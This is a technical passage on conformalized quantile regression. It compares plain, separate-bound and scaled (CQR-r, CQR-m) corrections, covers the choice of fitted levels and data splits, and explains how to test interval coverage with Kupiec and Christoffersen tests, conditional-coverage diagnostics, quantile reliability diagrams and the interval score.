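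The guarantee also fails if new inputs are distributed differently from those in the calibration set. If the analyst knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, weighting the calibration scores by that ratio restores marginal coverage. However, the weighting makes the calibration set less informative. In the bounds that Isaev and colleagues derive, m weighted cases are about as informative as m divided by the average squared weight. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the calibration cases but 50% of the new ones. Its cases get a weight of 5 and the others get 0.56, so 1,000 calibration cases are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

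### Correcting each bound separately

A single correction controls the total share of misses but lets them fall mostly on one side. Romano and colleagues also give a version that controls each side. The analyst divides α into a share αL for misses below the interval and a share αU for misses above it, then uses two lists of scores:

- The lower correction cL is the k-th smallest value of L(x) − Y, with k = ⌈(1−αL)(m+1)⌉.
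- The upper correction cU is the k-th smallest value of Y − U(x), with k = ⌈(1−αU)(m+1)⌉.

The interval runs from L(x) − cL to U(x) + cU. With 99 calibration cases and αL = αU = 5%, both ranks are 95. Applying the same proof to each list shows that, on average, at most a share αL of new outcomes fall below the interval and at most a share αU fall above it.

Correcting each bound separately suits a reader who will use only one bound, or an analyst who chose asymmetric levels because misses on one side do more harm. For levels 0.02 and 0.92, the analyst would set αL = 0.02 and αU = 0.08. A single correction for both bounds would not preserve this split in the miss rate.

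Separate corrections can also shift an interval that is in the wrong place. *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* (2024) proves that adding a constant error to both fitted bounds does not change the width after separate corrections. With a single correction, the upper limit on the width grows in proportion to the error. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and both bounds are 0.5 too high, at −1.14 and 2.14. With a large calibration set, separate corrections move both bounds down by 0.5 and give a width of 3.29. A single correction moves both outwards by 0.19, gives a width of 3.68, and leaves 9% of outcomes below the interval and 1% above.

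In most tests, however, separate corrections made the intervals wider. In the experiments by Romano and colleagues, they raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks and from 1.40 to 1.57 for forests. Coverage stayed about the same for the networks and rose from 90.3% to 90.9% for the forests. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) reports wider intervals in about 69% of cases on average, excluding one data set where they were not usually wider. In its tests, separate corrections also did not improve the coverage of each bound in the groups where that coverage was worst.

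Skewed outcomes probably explain part of the extra width. Suppose the outcome is log-normal and the fitted bounds are its true 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles, 0.28 and 3.60. To reach 90% coverage, a single correction moves both bounds outward by 0.19, giving an interval from 0.09 to 3.79 with a width of 3.70. About 9.1% of outcomes fall above it and 0.9% below. Separate corrections that allow 5% of outcomes to miss on each side give an interval from 0.19 to 5.18, with a width of 4.99. The single correction's interval is 26% narrower because it leaves nearly all the misses in the long upper tail, which separate corrections are designed to prevent.

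Separate corrections also need more data. At a 90% level, with the 10% miss rate split equally between the two ends, a finite interval requires at least 19 calibration cases instead of 9. The most by which coverage can exceed the target also doubles, from 1/(m+1) to 2/(m+1), where m is the number of calibration cases. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) notes this doubling for intervals around a mean forecast.

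### Scaling the correction to the width

Plain CQR adds the same amount to an interval 2 units wide as to one 200 units wide. Two variants scale the correction instead. CQR-r divides each score by the width of the fitted interval:

S = max(L − Y, Y − U)/(U − L).

The correction sets c to the k-th smallest score, as before, and moves each bound outward by c·(U − L). If c is 0.1, every interval becomes 20% wider.

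CQR-m, which Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb proposed in 2019, also requires a fitted median, M. It scales each side by that side's distance from the median:

S = max((L − Y)/(M − L), (Y − U)/(U − M)).

The lower bound moves by c·(M − L) and the upper bound by c·(U − M), so the longer side of a skewed interval moves further. Both variants have the same coverage guarantee as plain CQR, since the proof works for any score that depends only on the case and the fitted model.

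Sesia and Candès prove in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that all three methods approach the interval between the true quantiles as both parts of the data grow, provided that the quantile estimates approach the true quantiles and the scores satisfy a mild condition. Any difference in width must therefore come from finite samples. Their definition of the correction has "largest" where it should have "smallest". With 99 cases, the 90th largest score would give 10% coverage instead of 90%.

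They tested the methods on 12 real data sets with a 90% target, using forests of 1,000 trees and neural networks with three layers. For 11 of the data sets, they kept 20% of cases for testing and varied the share of the rest used for training from 10% to 98%. For house prices, they trained on 15,000 cases, calibrated on 3,000 and tested on 3,613. They repeated each experiment 10 times. The table shows average widths in standardised units, so only widths in the same row are comparable.

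| Data set | CQR | CQR-r | CQR-m | Coverage of CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.521 | 89.9% |
| Protein structure | 0.995 | 1.048 | 1.114 | 89.1% |
| Blog feedback | 1.269 | 1.462 | 1.351 | 90.5% |
| Community crime | 1.461 | 1.548 | 1.617 | 89.6% |
| Concrete strength | 0.378 | 0.387 | 0.384 | 87.5% |
| Facebook comments, set 1 | 1.117 | 1.188 | 1.164 | 90.1% |
| Facebook comments, set 2 | 1.110 | 1.172 | 1.116 | 90.0% |
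| House prices | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.492 | 90.2% |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 2.300 | 2.349 | 2.442 | 90.2% |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 2.309 | 2.467 | 2.467 | 89.7% |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 2.201 | 2.273 | 2.343 | 89.9% |
| School achievement | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 90.5% |

Plain CQR gave the narrowest intervals on every data set. Intervals from the other two methods were usually only slightly wider, by a median of about 4% for CQR-r and 5% for CQR-m, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions. Each width comes from the model and training share that worked best for that method, so an analyst who has to choose these in advance may do slightly worse.

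CQR-m also produced some extremely wide intervals. Its score divides by the distance between a bound and the median, which can be close to zero. CQR-r has this problem less often because it divides by the whole width.

Plain CQR can produce narrower intervals on average than CQR-r but cover some kinds of cases less often than intended. Suppose that outcomes are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the cases and 4 in the other half. The fitted bounds are the true 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles, so they cover 80% of outcomes in both groups. With a large calibration set, CQR-r widens every interval by 28%, giving 90% coverage in both groups and an average width of 8.22. Plain CQR moves every bound outward by 0.66. Its average width is 7.73, but it covers 94.8% of the first group and 85.2% of the second.

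The table by Sesia and Candès compares average widths and overall coverage, so it can't show how much of plain CQR's advantage comes from uneven coverage like this. CQR-r is worth trying if coverage must be similar for easy and hard cases and the fitted widths are roughly in the right proportion.

### Choosing the fitted levels before the correction

CQR guarantees the target coverage whatever the fitted levels are, so the analyst can choose levels that make the final intervals narrower. Sesia and Candès used cross-validation to find levels at which the uncorrected interval covered about 1−2α of outcomes, or 80% for a 90% target, and then used the correction to raise coverage to the target. They found that this generally gave narrower final intervals than fitting at α/2 and 1−α/2, which are 0.05 and 0.95 for a 90% target. Their appendix plots the results for individual data sets but doesn't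 report the average reduction in width.

When Romano and colleagues tuned their levels, cross-validation chose ones below the nominal level, so the uncorrected intervals aimed for less than 90% coverage. The corrected intervals were narrower than uncorrected ones fitted at 0.05 and 0.95, even though the uncorrected models had twice as much training data:

| Model | Width without CQR | Coverage without CQR | Width with CQR | Coverage with CQR |
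|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2.21 | 92.6% | 1.40 | 90.3% |
| Neural network | 1.50 | 88.9% | 1.40 | 90.0% |

They suggest tuning and negative corrections, which remove excess width, as reasons, but don't report how much each contributed. Repairing crossed bounds also slightly reduced the average width of the corrected network intervals, from 1.40 to 1.35.

The example with two equally common groups shows how the choice of levels can affect width even when the quantile estimates are perfect. The table applies plain CQR to the true quantiles at several pairs of levels, with a very large calibration set:

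| Fitted levels | Correction | Coverage, standard deviation 1 | Coverage, standard deviation 4 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.98 | −0.59 | 85.7% | 94.3% | 9.09 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 8.22 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | +0.66 | 94.8% | 85.2% | 7.73 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | +2.45 | 99.8% | 80.2% | 8.27 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | +5.13 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 10.25 |

Moderately narrow fitted intervals work best here because raising coverage takes less extra width in the easier group than in the harder one. If the quantile levels are too close to 0.50, the intervals stop adapting to the spread. When both levels are 0.50, both bounds are the median, and CQR produces a band of constant width.

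When the outcome is skewed, the choice of levels can narrow the interval further, as in the log-normal example. Quantiles closer to the median are also easier to estimate. For a symmetric outcome with a constant spread and known quantiles, the choice of levels makes no difference.

Tuning the levels to minimise width can therefore make coverage less even between groups and between the two sides of the interval. An analyst who needs similar coverage everywhere should keep the fitted levels near α/2 and 1−α/2, or use CQR-r. Other conformal methods are designed to minimise interval width directly.

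Tuning, including choosing the model, the number of trees or the learning rate, doesn't break the guarantee if it uses only the training part. Cross-validation within that part is also allowed, because the proof treats the fitted bounds as fixed and makes no assumption about how the analyst obtained them.

The coverage guarantee no longer applies if the calibration cases influence choices such as the pair of levels or the data split. For example, an analyst might try ten pairs of levels, correct each on the same calibration set and keep the narrowest result. This favours pairs whose corrections happened to be too small, so the calibration scores are no longer exchangeable with the score of a new case. Trying several random splits and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals causes the same problem. An analyst can make such comparisons and keep the guarantee by setting aside separate data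 for the final correction.

### How much data to use for each part

Using more of the data for training makes the fitted bounds more accurate, but it leaves less for calibration, which makes the correction more variable. Sesia and Candès found that training on 70% to 90% of the data was a reasonable compromise on all their data sets. The intervals adapted poorly to the inputs when the training share was small. When it was very large, they were sometimes narrower on average, but their coverage varied more.

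*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) shows how errors in the fitted bounds affect the corrected interval's width, without any assumption about the distribution. Suppose every fitted bound is within E of the true quantile. Each score is then within E of the score that the true quantiles would give, so the k-th smallest score is also within E of the k-th smallest under the true quantiles. The fitted bounds can change the width by at most 2E, and the correction can change it by at most another 2E. The corrected interval's width is therefore within 4E of the width obtained by correcting the true quantiles on the same calibration set. This result is weak because E is the largest error for any input, which may be far above the typical error.

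Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, bound the average difference between the width of a CQR interval and that of the true equal-tailed interval. With n training cases and m calibration cases, the bound is proportional to

1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m).

Raising the nominal level from 90% to 99% cuts α from 0.1 to 0.01 and multiplies the second term by 100. In simulations, the width error at small α grew roughly as α^(−2.24), close to the predicted α^(−2). The proof assumes that the true quantiles are linear and that the outcome has a limited range, within which its density is never close to zero.

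Isaev and colleagues remove the need for a linear model and a limited range. They show that, with probability at least 1−δ, the average width error is at most

2(1 + b/a)·ε + [√(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + (2−α)/m]/a.

Here ε is a limit on the average error of each fitted bound, b is the highest density of the outcome, and a is a lower limit on the density near the two true quantiles. Both n and m must be large enough for the correction to stay near those quantiles. The first term depends on the training data and the second on the calibration data. The second term shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many calibration cases.

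These bounds describe how the error shrinks better than they predict its size. For a standard normal outcome, a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the calibration term is about 0.5. But if the fitted quantiles are correct, the standard deviation of the actual width across calibration sets is only about 0.09.

The best split between training and calibration data also depends on how quickly the model learns. Das and colleagues studied the split for bands of constant width around a mean forecast, so their results apply to CQR only by analogy. For linear regression, the average width is smallest when the two parts grow in proportion, and an equal split worked well in simulations with five inputs. A kernel smoother, which averages the outcomes of nearby cases, is more flexible and learns more slowly, so its training part should grow as m^(1+d/4), where m is the size of the calibration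 part and d is the number of inputs. These results favour a larger training share for flexible models, which fits the 70% to 90% that Sesia and Candès recommend for forests and networks.

Yao and colleagues gave similar advice, based on an experiment with 8,192 cases. They also used a band of constant width, in their case around a median forecast. Unless α was extremely small, a wide range of splits between training and calibration data gave similar widths, and only very uneven splits did badly. For α above about 0.04, extra training data helped more than extra calibration data. For α of 0.003 or less, the widths were erratic whatever the split.

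The calibration set also has to be large enough for the realised coverage to be close to the target. At a level of 90%, the standard deviation of the realised coverage is about one percentage point with 900 calibration cases. An analyst with 10,000 cases can set aside that many and still train on more than 90% of the data. If there are only 400 cases, holding out a quarter of them gives a standard deviation of about 3 points and leaves 300 for the fit. With so few cases, the leave-one-out corrections are a better choice for a linear model because they use every case for both fitting and calibration.

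## Checking coverage against the nominal level

Empirical coverage is an estimate, so it will rarely equal the nominal level exactly, even for a perfect interval. With n independent test outcomes and a true coverage of 1−α, its standard error is

√(α(1−α)/n).

Suppose 212 of 250 outcomes fall inside a 90% interval, so the empirical coverage is 84.8%. If the true coverage were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/250), or 1.9 percentage points. The empirical coverage is therefore 2.7 standard errors below the target. With a true coverage of 90%, coverage this low would occur in fewer than 1% of samples.

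To compute a confidence interval for the true coverage, the analyst uses the observed coverage of 84.8% in the standard error formula instead of the nominal level. The standard error is √(0.848 × 0.152/250), or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 89%.

Coverage must be measured on new outcomes. Coverage on the calibration set is uninformative because the correction is chosen to bring it to the target. A test also measures the coverage of one fitted interval rather than the method's average coverage. With 99 calibration cases, the realised coverage of a CQR interval varies with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and sampling noise from 250 test outcomes raises the standard deviation of the measured coverage to about 3.5 points. A result of 84.8% is then good evidence that this interval covers too little but weak evidence against CQR.

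Small shortfalls take many forecasts to detect. With 475 forecasts, the difference between 95% and 93% equals two standard errors, but a 5% test would still pass an interval with 93% coverage about half the time. The number of forecasts that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of p₁ when the target is p₀ is roughly

n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]².

| Target | True coverage | Forecasts needed |
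|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 320 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,860 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 95% | 93% | 1,030 |
| 99% | 98% | 980 |

With a very large test set, even a small gap between coverage and the nominal level can be statistically significant. With 100,000 outcomes, a coverage of 89.7% is more than three standard errors below a nominal 90%, though few readers would care about the difference.

### Counting misses on each side

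Suppose that, of 1,000 outcomes tested against an equal-tailed 90% interval, 15 fall below it and 85 above. The total of 100 misses matches the nominal 10%, but about 50 should fall on each side, with a standard error of 6.9, so both counts are off by about five standard errors. Too few outcomes fall below the lower bound and too many above the upper one, so both bounds are too low. Anyone using the upper bound as a limit that 95% of outcomes stay under would find that only 91.5% do.

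The same counts would be unremarkable for an interval meant to run from the 0.02 quantile to the 0.92 quantile, since the expected numbers are 20 below and 80 above. The analyst should compare each count with the number expected from the intended tail probability. The fitted levels should not be used for this comparison if they were moved on purpose to correct the coverage.

Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, build both tails into their definition of calibration. For an equal-tailed interval they require

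P(Y < L) ≤ α/2 ≤ P(Y ≤ L),

and the matching condition at the upper bound. The inequalities matter when outcomes come in jumps. The earlier 90% interval for a fair die, from 1 to 6, passes because no roll is below 1 and a sixth of rolls are at or below it.

### Testing the rate and the order of misses

Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test of the overall rate in 1995, for value at risk. This is a bound that a bank's daily loss should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. The test compares how likely the data are under the observed miss rate and under the intended one. With x misses in n forecasts, the statistic is

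LR_rate = 2·[x·ln((x/n)/α) + (n−x)·ln((1−x/n)/(1−α))].

For 38 misses in 250 forecasts at α = 0.1, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2·[38·ln(1.52) + 212·ln(0.942)], or 6.6. If the true miss rate is α, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The p-value is about 1%.

The approximation is poor when misses are rare. A correct 99% bound has no misses in 250 days about 8% of the time. The statistic is then 5.03, so the test wrongly rejects the bound. Wallis (2001) recast the tests for interval forecasts as ordinary chi-squared tests on tables of counts and considered their exact distributions in small samples.

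Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature merely tested the overall rate, and set out a framework for conditional evaluation. Its best-known test asks whether a miss is more likely straight after another miss. Take 20 forecasts from an 80% interval, with 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss:

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

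Four misses in 20 is exactly the intended rate, so LR_rate is zero. The 19 steps from one forecast to the next tell a different story:

| | Followed by a hit | Followed by a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | n₀₀ = 14 | n₀₁ = 1 | π₀₁ = 1/15 |
| After a miss | n₁₀ = 1 | n₁₁ = 3 | π₁₁ = 3/4 |

The test compares these two separate miss rates with a single pooled rate, π = 4/19:

LR_order = 2·ln{ [(1−π₀₁)^n₀₀ · π₀₁^n₀₁ · (1−π₁₁)^n₁₀ · π₁₁^n₁₁] / [(1−π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) · π^(n₀₁+n₁₁)] }.

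Here the logarithm of the numerator is −5.92 and the logarithm of the denominator is −9.78, so LR_order is 7.7, well above 3.84. With so few forecasts, a direct count is a useful check. If four misses are placed at random among 20 forecasts, they form a single run in only 17 of the 4,845 possible arrangements, or 0.35%.

Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of rate and order, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 5.99. Strictly, both statistics must use the same 19 forecasts. Dropping the first forecast makes LR_rate 0.01 and the total 7.7, which exceeds the threshold.

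The test checks only whether each hit or miss depends on the one immediately before it. If the 20 forecasts cover four working weeks and the interval misses every Monday and no other day, the miss rate is still 20% and LR_order is only 1.6. A table of misses by weekday would show the fault immediately.

Malecka (2021) describes Christoffersen's test as the industry standard but cites several studies that found its power unsatisfactory. A likely reason is that consecutive misses are rare. A 95% interval should miss about 12 times in 250 forecasts, and if the misses are independent, the expected number of consecutive pairs is less than one. Even if a miss tripled the chance of another on the next forecast, we would expect only about two such pairs.

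### Forecasts that overlap or move together

Both tests assume that a perfect interval's misses are independent. This assumption fails when forecast periods overlap. If a forecaster predicts each day the change over the next five days, neighbouring outcomes share four of their five days, so one large shock can cause several misses in a row.

When forecast periods overlap and daily changes are independent and normally distributed, the misses of a perfect 90% interval have correlations of about 0.44, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03 at gaps of one to four days. The variance of the empirical coverage grows by a factor of one plus twice the sum of these correlations, or 2.6. The 250 forecasts are therefore only as informative as 96 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.1 points. The earlier result of 84.8% is 1.7 standard errors below the target instead of 2.7. Kupiec's test would reject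 good intervals too often. In Christoffersen's test, dependence caused by the overlap would count as a fault in the intervals.

Using every fifth forecast removes the overlap but leaves only 50 forecasts. The analyst can instead keep every forecast and use a standard error that allows for the correlation.

Misses can also be correlated across places on the same day. If 250 outcomes come from 50 shops on five days, and misses in different shops on the same day have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the estimated coverage is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, times what it would be if the misses were independent. The 250 outcomes then estimate coverage about as precisely as 42 independent ones would.

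### What no method can guarantee

None of these tests shows whether coverage is right for particular inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove versions of the earlier result that no method can guarantee correct coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution and still give useful intervals. In Vovk's version, at almost every input whose individual probability is zero, a method with such a guarantee must give an infinitely long prediction set with probability at least 1−α.

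A finite sample can't rule out extreme outcomes at an input it doesn't contain. Suppose the input is a house's floor area, and a buyer asks about a house of exactly 83.217 square metres, an area that no house in the data has. Perhaps its price would resemble those of similar houses, or perhaps every house extremely close to that area sells for a billion. Both possibilities would almost certainly produce the same data. To guarantee coverage at that area in both cases, the interval must reach a billion, and the same argument works for any larger number.

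Smoothness assumptions rule out such surprises. Under regularity conditions, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the right conditional coverage as the sample grows. The result also does not apply to input values that recur. Vovk gives an example in which a 5% overall error rate is 10% for men and 0% for women, and shows that calibrating each category separately guarantees the chosen rate in both. CQR then needs a separate correction for each group, and enough calibration cases in each group to compute it.

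Barber and colleagues tried the milder requirement that intervals have 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because if the intervals missed more than 5% of the time in a group that makes up 10% of cases, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this. Even if the outcome is standard normal for every input, the intervals must have an average width of at least 5.61, compared with 3.92 for an ordinary 95% interval. Useful guarantees are possible only for a restricted collection of groups, such as a list fixed in advance.

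### Coverage by group, horizon and width

A check on test data can reveal places where coverage is wrong, but it can't guarantee that coverage is right everywhere.

The usual check is to compute coverage within groups. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) reports a simulation in which 80% of cases belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority with more variable outcomes. A neural network fitted at levels 0.05 and 0.95 covered 80% of the majority and 68% of the minority. The minority's intervals were four times as wide as the majority's, so anyone judging by width alone would have wrongly thought them cautious.

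When the data have no natural groups, the analyst can form groups from the inputs. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) splits test cases into four equal groups along the main direction in which their inputs vary, then plots each group's coverage against its mean interval width. On one data set, all five methods tested had coverage below the nominal level in the fourth group.

In a group of 100 cases with a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3.0 points. Among ten such groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one measured coverage will be more than 1.96 standard errors from the 90% target. A poor result in the worst group therefore needs confirming on fresh data.

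The groups should also depend only on what the forecaster knew beforehand. Grouping by the outcome makes even perfect intervals appear to have poor coverage, because the most extreme outcomes are the ones that fall outside them.

Coverage should be calculated separately for each forecast horizon. Suppose that 90% intervals for one, two, three and four weeks ahead cover 97%, 93%, 88% and 82% of outcomes. Pooled coverage is exactly 90%, but the intervals widen too slowly as the horizon grows.

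Interval width provides another way to group the test cases, and it is always available. Feldman and colleagues prove that if an interval has the same coverage at every input, whether it misses is independent of its width. The analyst can therefore divide the test cases into fifths by width and compare coverage, or calculate the correlation between width and misses. A positive correlation means that wider intervals miss more often, so the widths vary too little, while a negative one means that they vary too much.

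Even a serious fault produces a small correlation between interval width and misses. In the earlier example of plain CQR with two equally common groups, the narrow intervals covered 94.8% of outcomes and the wide ones 85.2%, but the correlation is only 0.16. With 250 test cases its standard error is about 0.06, so the check would probably detect the fault but could miss it.

An ordinary correlation detects only a straight-line trend. Feldman and colleagues also use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only if width and misses are fully independent. Neither measure can detect anything when all the intervals have the same width. They also can't detect that coverage is too low if it is 80% everywhere and the nominal level is higher, so the overall count is still needed.

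### Predicting the misses

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) search for groups with the wrong coverage by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90%. A classifier that does better on held-out cases has therefore found inputs where coverage is not 90%.

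Their recommended measure is easy to compute. Let Z be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let h(X) be the classifier's estimate of the coverage at X. The measure is the average of

sign(h(X) − (1−α)) · (Z − (1−α)).

If the classifier always picks the correct side of the target, this measure estimates the average distance between the conditional coverage and the target. In the two-group CQR example, it would be 4.8 points. A worse classifier gives a lower estimate on average, so the measure tends to understate the distance.

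Braun and colleagues tested it on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the spread of the outcome. They compared a band of constant width with ideal intervals made from the true quantiles, using 1,500 test cases and a 90% target:

| Check | Constant-width band | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Classifier measure | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
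| Average deviation across clusters of similar cases | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the input space | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The cluster check missed the fault, and the search for the worst slice found a fault even in the ideal intervals. That search picks the lowest of many noisy coverage estimates, and it was still unreliable with 50,000 test cases. The cluster check failed because the seven irrelevant inputs each influenced the clusters as much as the relevant one did. Splitting the cases by the relevant input would have revealed the problem, so group checks are still worthwhile when there is good reason to suspect a particular input.

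The choice of classifier affects how much deviation is detected. On eight real data sets, a grouping method detected on average 34% of the largest deviation that any method found, compared with 69% for LightGBM, a fast gradient-boosting program that Braun and colleagues suggest as the default. Braun and colleagues also split the measure into parts for overcoverage and undercoverage, which shows whether intervals are too wide in some places or too narrow in others.

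### Reliability diagrams for quantiles

When a check finds a fault, reliability diagrams can help show which bound is wrong and where. *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate diagram for each bound. The horizontal axis shows the forecast bound, and the vertical axis shows the τ quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of about that size. If the bound is reliable, the curve follows the diagonal.

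Older versions sort the forecasts into bins of equal size, so the picture depends on the number of bins. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, let the data choose the bins by assuming that a higher forecast should never go with a lower quantile. Their procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the cases by the forecast bound and treat each case as its own group.
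2. Find two neighbouring groups in which the lower forecasts have the higher τ quantile of outcomes.
3. Merge them and recalculate the quantile.
4. Repeat until the quantiles never fall from one group to the next.

For example, median forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 might be followed by outcomes of 12, 25, 18 and 41. The outcome drops from 25 to 18 as the forecast rises from 20 to 30, so those two cases merge. Both get a height of 18, the smallest value with at least half of the merged outcomes at or below it. The plotted heights are therefore 12, 18, 18 and 41.

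A curve above the diagonal means that the bound is too low. This produces too many misses for an upper bound and too few for a lower bound, because the interval then extends further down than it should. A curve below the diagonal means that the bound is too high, which has the opposite effects.

If the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, adding a constant corrects the bound. Suppose instead that the true 0.95 quantile is 100, 200 or 300 in three kinds of case, and the fitted upper bounds are 120, 200 and 280. The curve passes through (120, 100), (200, 200) and (280, 300), so it is steeper than the diagonal. This bound is too high for the low cases and too low for the high ones. Its overall coverage might be close to 95%, but no constant shift will fix it, so the analyst needs to refit the model or rescale the bound. A curve flatter than the diagonal indicates bounds that vary too much. If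 the curve has a long horizontal stretch, higher forecasts in that range don't correspond to higher outcomes.

Even a reliable forecast's curve will vary somewhat by chance, particularly for extreme quantiles, so Gneiting and Resin add a band that shows how far it might stray. They generate the band by resampling the forecast errors, a method they call crude, which assumes that the errors are independent of the forecasts. This assumption fails where the spread grows with the forecast, as it does in the food-spending data, and the band is then only a rough guide.

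The term "reliability diagram" also refers to a simpler plot. In *Parity Calibration*, Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) plot each of 100 evenly spaced levels against the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile for that level. This plot checks only overall rates, so the upper bound in the last example could pass it.

The quantile diagram can also miss errors, because it groups cases by the value of a single bound. If two kinds of case receive the same upper bound, but it is too high for one and too low for the other, the errors can cancel and leave the curve on the diagonal. Plotting a separate diagram for each kind of case would reveal the errors.

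## Scoring width and coverage together

The usual measure of sharpness is the mean width, the average of U − L over the test cases. It has the same units as the outcome, so a mean width of 120 customers can't be compared with one of 15 °C. Engineering papers therefore often divide it by R, the difference between the largest and smallest outcomes. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) calls the result the normalized mean prediction interval width, or NMPIW, while other papers call it PINAW.

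Dividing width by R does not change the ranking of two methods on the same test data, and it is an unreliable way to compare results across data sets. R depends only on the largest and smallest outcomes, and it tends to grow with the number of cases. For standard normal outcomes, the expected range is 5.0 with 100 cases and 6.5 with 1,000. The correct 90% interval is 3.29 wide at both sizes, so its normalized width falls from about 66% to about 51%.

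Neither version of the width compares methods fairly when their coverage differs. For a standard normal outcome, a forecaster whose coverage falls from 90% to 85% narrows the interval from 3.29 to 2.88 without knowing anything more about the outcome. Equal widths can also mislead. Allen and colleagues repeated the earlier simulation in which each outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knew μ, another centred the interval one unit too high or too low at random, and a third used −μ by mistake. Their intervals were all 3.29 wide but covered 88%, 73% and 56% of 1,000 outcomes, respectively.

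### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, adds a penalty for misses to the width:

IS(L, U; y) = (U − L) + (2/α)·(L − y)₊ + (2/α)·(y − U)₊.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome misses it. Suppose the interval runs from 300 to 420. An outcome of 400 falls inside the interval, so the score is the width, 120. An outcome of 435 misses by 15, so the score is 120 + 20 × 15 = 420.

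The interval score is also 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds:

IS(L, U; y) = (2/α)·[ρ_{α/2}(y − L) + ρ_{1−α/2}(y − U)].

If the outcome y is inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − L) and (α/2)(U − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. If y is above U, the losses are (α/2)(y − L) and (1 − α/2)(y − U). Writing y − L as (U − L) + (y − U) turns their sum into (α/2)(U − L) + (y − U), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. The case below L works the same way.

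For the outcome of 400, the pinball losses are 0.05 × 100 = 5 and 0.05 × 20 = 1, and 20 times their sum is 120. For 435, they are 0.05 × 135 = 6.75 and 0.95 × 15 = 14.25, and 20 times their sum is 420. An analyst who fits quantiles at α/2 and 1−α/2 therefore already minimizes the interval score on the training data.

In the simulation by Allen and colleagues, the three forecasters with equal widths had average scores of 4.23, 6.55 and 14.55. The score can also separate methods whose coverage is nearly the same. On data about the number of comments on Facebook posts, intervals from a neural network with CQR had an average width of 1.11 and covered 90% of outcomes, while intervals from a quantile network without CQR had an average width of 1.57 and covered 89%. CQR did better on both width and coverage, but its score was worse, at 6.17 compared with 4.34. Its misses were about twice as large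 on average, which can be seen by subtracting the width from each score and dividing by 20.

The interval score also reflects uneven coverage. In the earlier example with two equally common groups, plain CQR and CQR-r both covered 90% overall, with average widths of 7.73 and 8.22. Their expected interval scores are 10.57 and 10.31, where lower is better. Plain CQR scores worse despite its narrower intervals because it undercovers the group with the larger spread, where outcomes outside the interval tend to be farther from it.

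Some analysts change the weight on width. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) multiplies the width by a factor γ and notes that the score is no longer strictly proper unless γ is 1. A score is strictly proper if only the true answer minimizes its expected value. Dividing the modified score by γ returns the weight on width to 1 and changes the penalty to 2/(γα), which is the penalty for an interval at level 1−γα. With α = 0.1, the modified score therefore rewards an 80% interval when γ is 2 and a 95% interval when γ is 0.5. An analyst who cares more about width would do better to state a lower nominal level than to change the weight.

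### What makes a score bad

*Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* reports coverage, normalized width and the interval score side by side, on the grounds that no single measure is the gold standard. Reporting all three is sensible because two methods can have the same interval score even when one has wider intervals and higher coverage.

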